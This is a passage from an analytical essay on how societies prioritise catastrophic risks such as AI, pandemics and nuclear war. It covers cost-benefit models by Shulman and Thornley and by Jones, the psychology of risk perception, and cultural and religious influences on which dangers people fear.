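The first factor is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. The intermediate terms cancel, so the formula is true by definition.

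Suppose the world spends $100 million on a hazard with an expected loss of 1 million lives, and 1% more money would prevent 0.05% of that loss. An extra $1 million would then save 500 lives. If the world already spent $1 billion, the same $1 million would be only a 0.1% increase and would save 50.

The formula's result depends on which spending one counts, and that choice can change the result far more than most disagreements about policy would. An extra $1 million would raise AI safety philanthropy by about 0.18% but climate finance by only 0.00005%, so AI looks about 3,600 times as neglected. If people spend only a twentieth of climate finance for the sake of the climate, the ratio falls to about 180.

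Another weakness is that people using the framework often assume early money does the most good. A vaccine that costs $1 billion to develop saves nobody if the money runs out halfway, so the second half-billion is worth more than the first. A small field may also lack trained people, so if AI safety donations triple in a year, some of the new money will probably raise salaries or go to weaker projects before it produces much more research.

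Spending may also be low because nothing works. Tractability should account for this, but it is the hardest of the three factors to measure, and people who are already enthusiastic about a cause can easily overestimate it. The framework seems most useful for choosing which problems to study further. A funder who can directly estimate what a particular grant would achieve doesn't need it.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies

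A government can also ask whether a measure is worth more than it costs. American agencies do this for safety rules using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. This figure is based on small risks, so it doesn't mean that anyone would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death.

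The United States has about 340 million people. If a programme cut everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, it would save 340,000 lives on average, and the benefit would be:

340 million × 1/1,000 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

That is about a tenth of what the American economy produces in a year. The calculation ignores other countries and all future generations.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use this kind of analysis to argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war (5% for the last), they put the risk at 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade if it stays constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, ten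 times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a set of measures that includes better vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Then they choose cautious values for the rest of the calculation:

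| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply the 0.1-point cut by 5/9, the share of humanity that would die | 0.055 points less risk for each American |
| Multiply by 330 million Americans | 181,500 lives |
| Multiply by $7 million, the lowest official value | $1.27 trillion |
| Discount by 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |

The benefit is still well above the cost. About 80% of it goes to Americans alive today, so the result does not depend on caring about people in the distant future. With values that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

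They prefer this argument to one based on the future generations that extinction would prevent. That argument can justify almost any sacrifice, including deep cuts to pensions and medical care, for a tiny reduction in risk, and they think voters would never accept it. They also point out that cooperation between countries makes more measures worthwhile. A programme that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone, but not for a group of countries that split the cost.

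The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine 1,000 versions of our world and agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They may well be right, but they rely on this seeming plausible, and readers who put the starting risk much lower than Ord does have little reason to agree. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the measures break even if they prevent a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600.

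The cost-benefit test also applies to the measures as a package. Measures against biological threats make up about 94% of the itemised costs, and the wastewater network alone costs $122 billion. The package could pass the test even if that network were a poor investment. The AI part costs up to $10 billion and, by the same arithmetic, would pay for itself if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000.

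Pandemic spending can be justified without predicting an unprecedented disaster. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens once a century, cutting its yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that. This seems the most secure part of their argument, since it relies on an event that has already happened.

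A measure that passes a cost-benefit test may still not deserve priority, because many road safety and health programmes pass too. A government that cannot fund them all should start with those that save the most lives per dollar.

### Jones's model of AI risk

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a society should give up to make advanced AI safer. He starts with COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those infected. Many AI experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount, but at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year.

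In the model, one representative person decides how much to consume and how much to spend on safety. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. Spending x reduces the chance of extinction like this:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. The first term is the risk that remains however much society spends. The second shrinks as spending grows, at a rate that depends on α. The baseline gives no weight to future generations and assumes that δ₀ is 1%, that spending can remove half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk.

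With these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
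| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including risks anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year, which is over 500 times what the philanthropists on Manifund's list gave in 2025. Jones told Gilson he could not name the exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

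However, in a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best spending falls to zero once the ten-year risk is below roughly 0.3%. Spread evenly to 2100, the AI specialists' forecast in the 2022 tournament comes to about 0.4% per decade, and the superforecasters' to about 0.05%. The model could therefore justify a large programme if the specialists are right and none if the superforecasters are, so its result still depends on the disputed probabilities.

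Jones's result of zero comes partly from his assumption that even the first dollars spent reduce risk fairly little. In his baseline, $400 billion would cut the risk of extinction by about 0.004 percentage points, whereas Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 points. Some of this gap arises because Shulman and Thornley cover three hazards and a less severe outcome, but neither estimate is based on measurements of what safety work achieves. If a few cheap measures, such as testing systems before release, work much better than the average, they could be worth paying for even where Jones's model gives zero.

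It is also hard to imagine a field of this size absorbing $310 billion a year. But in the COVID-19 comparison, "spending" meant lost economic activity, not a research budget. If we count the income a country would give up by developing AI more slowly, 1% of GDP seems less far-fetched.

A second model supports the same conclusion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, finds that even people who put the danger at about 1%, near the bottom of the range among AI experts, should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. That figure assumes the risk would be removed completely, which nobody knows how to do.

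### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

If each hazard justified giving up 10% or 15% of GDP, a society could not simply add the amounts. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it may be wrong to prevent every catastrophe even when each one is worth preventing on its own.

In one of their examples, two catastrophes are certain to happen unless people prevent them, and each would halve later consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption now and 35% later. Consumption starts at 1, and welfare is −(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later), so a number closer to zero is better. Under this formula, the same loss reduces welfare more when people are poorer.

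| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People would pay up to 40% of consumption to prevent either of the two catastrophes while the other still threatens. Preventing each one costs 35%, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve both projects. But after paying to prevent one, people would give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to prevent the other. That is less than it costs, so the best choice is to prevent one and accept the other.

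The second catastrophe also raises the value of preventing the first. People would pay 40% to prevent the first, but only 33% if the second did not exist. A future with another disaster in it is poorer, so whatever people can save matters more to them.

Even dealing with the worst catastrophe first can be a mistake. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, preventing one of three catastrophes offers by far the largest benefit compared with its cost, so a society that could prevent only one should choose that one. But if it can prevent more than one, the best plan is to prevent the other two and leave the first alone.

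These results matter only when the projects are large relative to the economy or very numerous. A government can judge a $10 billion AI safety programme separately from other projects because the programme would hardly change the country's wealth, but it could not judge Jones's 15.8% of GDP that way. If similar models for pandemics and nuclear war also gave answers above 10%, the government would have to work out all three amounts together.

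In the two-catastrophe example, people survive but get poorer. When hazards can kill everyone, preventing one can make it *more* worthwhile to prevent the next. If two independent hazards each have a 50% chance of ending humanity, the chance of survival is 25%. Removing one hazard raises that chance by 25 points, to 50%, and removing the other raises it by 50 points, to 100%. With more realistic numbers, the effect nearly disappears. If nuclear war had a 1% chance of killing everyone, removing that danger would make work on AI risk only about 1% more valuable.

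## Which habits of mind make people underrate a catastrophe?

People judge dangers partly by the examples they remember, and their concern grows far more slowly than the number of victims. Both habits could make them underrate a catastrophe that has never happened. But vivid or unfamiliar dangers can also seem larger than they are, so psychology doesn't imply that people underrate every hazard. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman argues that Americans set their priorities mostly by their values, not by mistaken ideas about how large each risk is.

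*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, was probably the first systematic attempt to apply research on habits of mind that distort judgment to human extinction. Yudkowsky said the experiments he cited were robust. But when psychologists repeated many famous experiments in the 2010s, they often found weaker effects or none, so some of his evidence now looks stronger than the rest.

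### Judging by remembered examples

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most chose the first, although all five are more common in third place. Words that begin with R come to mind more easily than words with R as the third letter, such as "park". Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called availability.

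The letter experiment has not held up well. When Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a wider range of letters in 1998, ease of recall did not explain people's answers. The evidence from causes of death is better. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people greatly overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. Part of this pattern arises because people who are unsure of a number tend to guess towards the middle. But Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely matched the coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89.

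Remembered examples can also make people complacent. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains, where residents treated the worst recent flood as the worst possible one and often refused even heavily subsidised insurance. Dams made floods rarer, but each flood did so much more damage that average yearly damage rose. He suggests that people similarly underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened.

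If people judge a risk by availability, or how easily examples come to mind, they would have feared AI too little, at least before the break-ins of 2026, because there were few real accidents to remember. Films about robot uprisings complicate this prediction, since an invented example may come to mind as easily as a real one. People's fear of nuclear war would follow the news, as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine, and they would judge climate change by the weather. In a 2011 study by Ye Li and colleagues, people who thought the day was warmer than usual believed more strongly in global warming.

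Once a disaster has happened, people tend to think anyone could have predicted it. In an experiment Yudkowsky describes, people judged whether a city should have guarded against a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% said no precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% called the city negligent, and a warning about hindsight made no difference. This habit can lead people to prepare too narrowly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States banned box-cutters from planes, which did nothing to prevent other kinds of attack.

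### When the numbers get large

In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, a pattern psychologists call scope insensitivity.

Slovic found that people can value each life less when more lives are at risk, and he called this psychic numbing. In a 1997 study, he, David Fetherstonhaugh and others asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. That works out to about $1,100 per life saved in the smaller group and $100 in the larger one.

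If concern rose by one unit for each tenfold increase in deaths, a disaster that killed 8 million people would cause 6.9 units of concern and one that killed 8 billion would cause 9.9. Concern would be only about 1.4 times as great for a thousand times as many deaths.

Later research supports a milder version of these results. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson reviewed surveys of what people would pay for public goods and found that, in most of them, people would pay at least somewhat more for a larger benefit. A related claim, that people give more to one named victim than to many anonymous ones, has weaker support. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave $2.38 on average to a named girl and $1.14 when they saw only statistics. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people and found no such difference.

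Yudkowsky suspects that extinction triggers a different way of thinking, in which people who would never hurt a child say that humanity may not deserve to survive. But in recent American surveys, only about 7% said that extinction within a century would be good. Scope insensitivity should weaken concern about every very large disaster, so it can't explain why one gets much less attention than another of the same size.

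### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine qualities, such as whether people choose the risk and whether scientists understand it. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. These were dread, the degree to which a hazard feels uncontrollable, fatal and catastrophic, and unfamiliarity, which is higher for hazards that are new, invisible or poorly understood. In related work, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30, while experts ranked it 20th.

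In 2016 Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated the 1978 study and found much the same dimensions. However, the original researchers had averaged everyone's answers before comparing hazards. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that these dimensions explain only about a fifth of the differences in how individuals judge a risk.

An AI that escaped human control would be dreadful and unfamiliar, so people who picture one are likely to fear it more than its probability justifies. Nuclear war is also likely to provoke great dread. Climate change is likely to provoke less, because it is slower and usually takes the form of familiar weather. Yet in one of Rethink Priorities' *AI surveys*, of 2,407 American adults, 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while an estimated 68% had little or no day-to-day worry about AI's effects. This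 may be because most people think of a chatbot when they hear "AI".

### Optimism about one's own future

In 1980, Neil Weinstein asked 258 American students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 future events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to have good experiences and less likely to have bad ones, such as divorce or an early heart attack. It seems impossible for most of them to be less likely than average to suffer a misfortune.

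Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed in 2011 that most people can be right when they say their risk is below average. If 5% of people will get a disease and everybody knows who will get it, the other 95% can truthfully say so. Surveys that ask only for comparisons can therefore make people look too optimistic when nobody has made a mistake.

This kind of optimism also applies poorly to extinction, because no one can have a better than average chance of surviving an event that kills everyone. It applies better to disasters with survivors, such as famines or heatwaves, which people may expect to kill mainly others. Optimism about humanity's future might lower people's estimates of the danger, but it also makes the loss seem worse. In a US survey of 183 people by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, more optimistic people judged extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.32).

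### When vivid risks loom too large

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "probability neglect" in 2002 for reacting to how bad an outcome is while largely ignoring how likely it is. He relied partly on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay a median of $1 and $18, respectively.

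Sunstein blamed strong emotion for people's weak response to probability. But Peter McGraw and colleagues found in 2010 that people also respond weakly to the probability of dull outcomes that aren't sums of money. Working out 1% of $20 is much easier than working out 1% of an electric shock or an ordinary household object. Emotion may therefore be only part of the cause.

Concrete details can have a similar effect. In a 1993 experiment that Yudkowsky recounts, business students bound for Bangkok were willing to pay more for terrorism insurance when it covered less, averaging $17.19 for the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip.

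People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will go wrong. If seven independent disasters each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 52%. People might therefore overrate the risk of a nuclear war or robot uprising that they can picture and still underrate the total risk of extinction.

### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

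Parfit thought that losing the last 1% of humanity would be worse than losing the first 99%, and he expected most people to disagree. Nobody had tested that expectation, Stefan Schubert explains in the Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested it in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They report 2,507 participants in total, but the sample sizes they list for members of the public and students add up to 2,485.

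Researchers asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. The researchers chose 80% to make recovery more plausible. Most people ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. These people then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

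Other groups answered the same questions about altered scenarios. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, people read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that survivors could recover. The last scenario described a future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach even after losing 80% of its people.

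| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

All the increases among the public and students were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the United States. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the victims and forget the future. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

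Forgetting the future is a bias only if people would care about it once they remembered. About half of the British participants did not agree with Parfit after the reminder, which may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The utopian version changed the facts of the scenario as well as what people paid attention to. The 183 participants in the American survey expected the real future to be only about as good as the present. Someone who counts only deaths among people now alive should find the first difference four times as large as the second, because it involves 80% of humanity instead of 20%.

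The finding cannot explain indifference to catastrophes in general, since people who think losing 80% of humanity is almost as bad as losing everyone have strong reason to prevent both. It may matter more for how people rank the hazards. The case for ranking AI above nuclear war rests largely on the risk of extinction, so it is much weaker for anyone who doesn't find extinction uniquely bad.

### A 5% chance, and a 30% threshold

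*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 participants in total. In the first study, the median American gave a 5% chance of extinction within a century and the median Chinese participant gave 15%, although the difference between the two samples was not statistically significant. When asked how likely extinction would have to be before it became the highest priority of governments and society, the median American said 30% and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

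In a separate American sample, people ranked reducing extinction risk sixth of eight issues, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. A feeling of helplessness doesn't seem to explain the low ranking, since 92% of the Americans in the first study thought humanity could reduce the risk. They wanted a median of 11% of global income spent on it and thought the world currently spent 2%.

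In the first American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, but 71% set the level of risk that would justify that priority above their own estimate of the risk. At least a third must therefore have given both answers, which are hard to reconcile.

The ranking itself is easier to defend. A 5% chance over a century that 8 billion people die comes to 400 million expected deaths, or 4 million a year. Cancer alone kills about 10 million people a year. So someone who gives no weight to future generations can put health care first without misjudging anything, especially if she thinks hospitals save lives more reliably than any plan to prevent extinction would.

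Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's minds in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. This made the stakes of extinction easier to see and lowered the median threshold for extinction risk from 20% to 9.5%. But it hardly changed people's preferences between spending on extinction risk and on five other issues. On a scale from −3 to +3, these averaged 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

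In another experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an event's probability by its consequences. Most of them learned the method, but the training did not increase the priority they gave to extinction. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group, so thinking carefully about probability seems to have made extinction seem less likely to them.

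Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their control groups give some reason to doubt this. On the same scale and for the same five issues, the control group's average preference was +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. The participants and the earlier questions differed between experiments, so we can't tell what caused the gap. But it is far larger than the effect of either argument, which we wouldn't expect if people had firm views.

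A public event at Harvard may have been more persuasive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who answered the same questions before and after the event. The share who strongly agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. However, the audience was already sympathetic, as 93% had agreed at least somewhat before the event, compared with 70% in a national poll, and they didn't have to rank AI against health care.

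### Friedman's objection

In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman argues that people's misjudgments of risk play only a limited part in public priorities, though they may matter in some cases. He surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks. He showed them two risks at a time and asked either which had killed more Americans in the previous year, which was more unfair to its victims, or which the government should spend more to reduce. He ranked the risks by how often people chose each one.

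People ranked the dangers by deaths rather well, with a correlation of 0.82 between their ranking and the official statistics. This is compatible with Lichtenstein's findings, because someone can know that diabetes kills more people than murder does and still get both numbers badly wrong.

But that knowledge had little to do with how people wanted the government to spend money. Friedman used six of the rankings together to predict spending priorities. A 10-percentage-point increase in how often people chose a risk as more unfair went with a 4.1-point increase in how often they gave it priority. The corresponding increase was 3.4 points for the government's responsibility to reduce the risk and only 1.1 points for the harm the risk caused. People ranked terrorism third in priority but 51st for deaths. They thought it exceptionally unfair and believed the government had a special duty to prevent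 it.

The table gives the ranks of some catastrophic hazards among the 100 risks, with 1 as the highest.

| Risk | Spending priority | Deaths last year | Unfairness | Government responsibility | Harm in a disastrous year | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 21 | 98 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Pandemics | 37 | 82 | 15 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| Climate change | 38 | 89 | 78 | 28 | 61 | 46 |
| AI | 88 | 96 | 93 | 69 | 97 | 90 |
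| Asteroid impact | 97 | 99 | 94 | 83 | 85 | 95 |

The survey took place well before ChatGPT, so AI's ranks are out of date. Nuclear war ranked first for responsibility but 21st for spending, and that gap is still instructive. As Friedman points out, someone can believe that preventing nuclear war is the government's job and also want it to spend less on nuclear weapons.

Friedman's evidence is strongest for risks that kill people every year. Nuclear war and AI had killed almost nobody in the year before the survey, so people who ranked them low for deaths were right, but this doesn't show whether they understood the worst case. Their rankings for a disastrous year suggest that many did not. People put heart disease, contaminated drinking water, cancer and drunk driving above nuclear war, and AI below bicycle accidents. But correcting this mistake might not have changed their priorities much,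 since disaster potential had no clear link with spending priority in Friedman's main analysis.

Friedman's results are correlations, and he accepts that people may cite fairness to justify preferences they hold for other reasons. In a follow-up survey of 500 people, respondents often called a risk unfair because victims couldn't control their exposure or because it caused extreme suffering. Both reasons are close to the qualities that make people dread a hazard. The same reaction can therefore look like an emotional bias in Slovic's research and a moral judgement in Friedman's.

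### Telling bias from values

One way to tell misjudgment from a difference in values is to correct a person's mistake and see whether their priorities change. A voter who wants to spend more on pandemics after learning how many people they could kill had probably misjudged the danger. If she accepts the new figure and keeps her old priorities, her values are a more likely explanation, though she may also doubt that spending would help. Coleman's experiment with the city of one million came close to this test, and its result gives Friedman some support.

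A second test is to change a detail of the question that should not affect the answer. People's estimates of extinction risk fall about a million-fold when a pollster asks for odds instead of percentages, so the answers can't all express a considered judgement. The same is true of the third of Coleman's first American sample who gave contradictory answers about the top priority. Researchers could show such people both answers and ask which one they want to keep. If most kept the lower priority, it would be much harder to call that choice a bias.

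Other evidence makes it unlikely that people underrate catastrophes out of simple ignorance or indifference. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), American voters rated existential risks from AI as more likely than AI experts did. People also seem to value humanity's survival for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a population of 1 million at a time lasting 300,000 years to a larger population lasting a shorter time. Most of these studies do not measure what people would give up elsewhere to reduce extinction risk. The Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* project, which began in 2025, aims to measure this.

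Anyone who calls public opinion biased should say in advance which way they expect the bias to push it. Some of the habits below would lead people to fear AI too much and others too little, so critics can easily find one afterwards that fits an opinion they dislike. "Too much" and "too little" here mean compared with what the same person would think without the habit.

| Habit | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change | Strength of the evidence |
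|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by remembered examples | Too little, except after a well-known incident | Too little in quiet years, too much after a crisis | Too little about the worst cases, more in hot weather | Good for causes of death, poor for the original letter test |
| Scope insensitivity | Too little | Too little | Too little | Good for a weak response to numbers, poor for the named-victim effect |
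| Dread and unfamiliarity | Too much, if people picture a loss of control | Too much | Too little | The two dimensions replicate but explain few individual differences |
| Optimism about one's own future | Too little, but weakly | Too little, but weakly | Too little, mainly about harm to oneself | Disputed, and a poor fit for extinction |
| Probability neglect | Too much, if people picture a takeover | Too much | Too little about gradual harm, too much about vivid disasters | People do respond weakly to probability, but emotion may not be the cause |

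## How do religion, politics and culture shape which risks are feared?

Group loyalties help explain why neighbours who see the same news disagree about climate change. The habits of judging dangers by remembered examples and responding weakly to large numbers can't explain it, because nearly everyone has them. In the United States, party predicts fear of climate change very well and fear of AI much less well, though Democrats are now the more worried party on most questions about AI. Differences between countries are also large, but their causes are less clear.

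### Dangers that fit a way of life

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described the Lele, a people in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Lele suffered from fevers, tuberculosis, leprosy and many other diseases, but worried mainly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis. They blamed these misfortunes on wrongdoing by powerful people, such as village elders.

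Douglas and Wildavsky argued that no group in modern societies can worry about everything, so each pays most attention to dangers it can blame on people who threaten its way of life. *The role of cultural worldviews in predicating gambling risk perception and behavior* summarises the theory as a model with two dimensions and four main worldviews. Hierarchists worry about people who defy the social order. Egalitarians fear dangers they can blame on big business, such as pollution. Individualists fear limits on markets and personal freedom, and fatalists see little point in worrying about things they can't control.

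The theory is about which real dangers people choose to notice. Lightning did kill people, and a danger can be real and also convenient for a group's argument.

The cultural theory of risk clearly predicts that egalitarians will fear climate change because industry causes it, and that individualists will doubt it because the remedies restrict business. The theory is too flexible to predict much about AI. Egalitarians could fear the companies, individualists could fear regulators more than the technology, and hierarchists could fear a system that obeys nobody.

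### Kahan's tests on climate change

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, turned the theory into a questionnaire. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives", and their answers place them on two scales, one from egalitarian to hierarchical and the other from communitarian to individualist.

In 2012, Kahan and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. Egalitarian communitarians gave it an average of 7.4 and hierarchical individualists about 3.2. The researchers also tested everyone's knowledge of science and skill with numbers. The two groups were furthest apart among people with high scores, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused the disagreement.

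An earlier experiment by Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman suggests how this could happen. They showed 1,500 Americans the picture and impressive credentials of an invented scientist, then a passage from his book. In one version he called climate change a serious danger, and about 88% of egalitarian communitarians but only 23% of hierarchical individualists accepted him as a trustworthy expert. In the other version he said the evidence was too weak, and the figures were about 47% and 86%. If people treat only those who agree with them as experts, both groups can sincerely believe that the science supports their view.

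Critics have attacked the questionnaire more than the results. The psychologist Sander van der Linden argued in 2016 that the questionnaire is circular. Someone who says the government interferes too much has already expressed a political opinion, so Kahan may be using political attitudes to predict other political attitudes. Kahan also left out fatalists, although the original theory includes them. Lennart Sjöberg found that worldviews usually explain a tenth or less of the differences in how people judge risks. Worldviews may therefore matter much more for a politicised issue in America than for hazards in general.

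James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that distrusting an expert who contradicts you isn't necessarily biased. Someone with good reason to think the Earth is round, for example, should doubt a geographer who calls it flat. Kahan's experiment shows that people judge experts by their conclusions, but it can't separate loyalty to a group from ordinary reasoning based on different prior beliefs. It does show that more information alone is unlikely to end the disagreement.

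### God, people and the end of the world

Religion gives many people an account of how the world will end, and this might affect which threats they want to prevent. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about these beliefs in six pilot studies with 2,079 people. They then gave it to 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or not religious.

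The questionnaire measures how soon people expect the end, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much control they feel over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Nearly a third of the 1,409 respondents expected the world to end in their lifetime. The sample wasn't designed to mirror the country, but other surveys give similar figures. Aaron Earls of Lifeway Research cites a Pew survey in which 39% of Americans said "we are living in the end times".

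The third of Americans who expect the world to end do not necessarily expect extinction. Matthew Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean the end of the human species when they talk about the end of the world, while others mean a collapse of civilisation or a transformation that leads to utopia.

Each participant answered questions about one of five categories of risk, chosen at random. These included environmental risks such as climate change, geopolitical risks such as nuclear war, societal risks such as pandemics, and technological risks such as AI and disinformation. People who expected the world to end soon, or thought humans would cause it to end, saw the threats as more severe. Those who expected God to end it were less willing to support extreme action. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), beliefs about the end of the world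 accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the threats were.

These results combine all five categories, so we can't tell whether belief in a divine cause reduces support for climate policy more than it reduces support for AI rules. Only about 280 people answered questions about each category, and the technological group considered AI and disinformation together.

"Extreme action" is also an unusual test. StudyFinds lists spending 10% of GDP on the problem, declaring martial law and overthrowing the government. A believer who rejects martial law might still support better vaccines or a carbon tax. People who thought the end would be good were both more tolerant of risk and more willing to support extreme action. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*, reports that the researchers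 couldn't explain this, even after allowing for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

The study is correlational, so it cannot show that beliefs about the end of the world change how people respond to threats. The influence could run the other way, since someone who already fears nuclear war has a reason to expect humans to end the world soon. A gloomy outlook could also produce both answers. *Many fear the worst for humanity*, a University of Wollongong article on an earlier survey of attitudes to humanity's future, suggests that such answers mostly express a general loss of faith in the future, not a considered view of each risk.

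Religious belief doesn't simply make people passive. Evangelicals and Muslims scored high on belief in divine causes, but most participants in every group also thought humans would play a part. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on end-times belief and climate attitudes as mixed, and mentions young evangelicals for whom the apocalypse could mean renewal rather than destruction.

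### Will AI divide the parties as climate change has?

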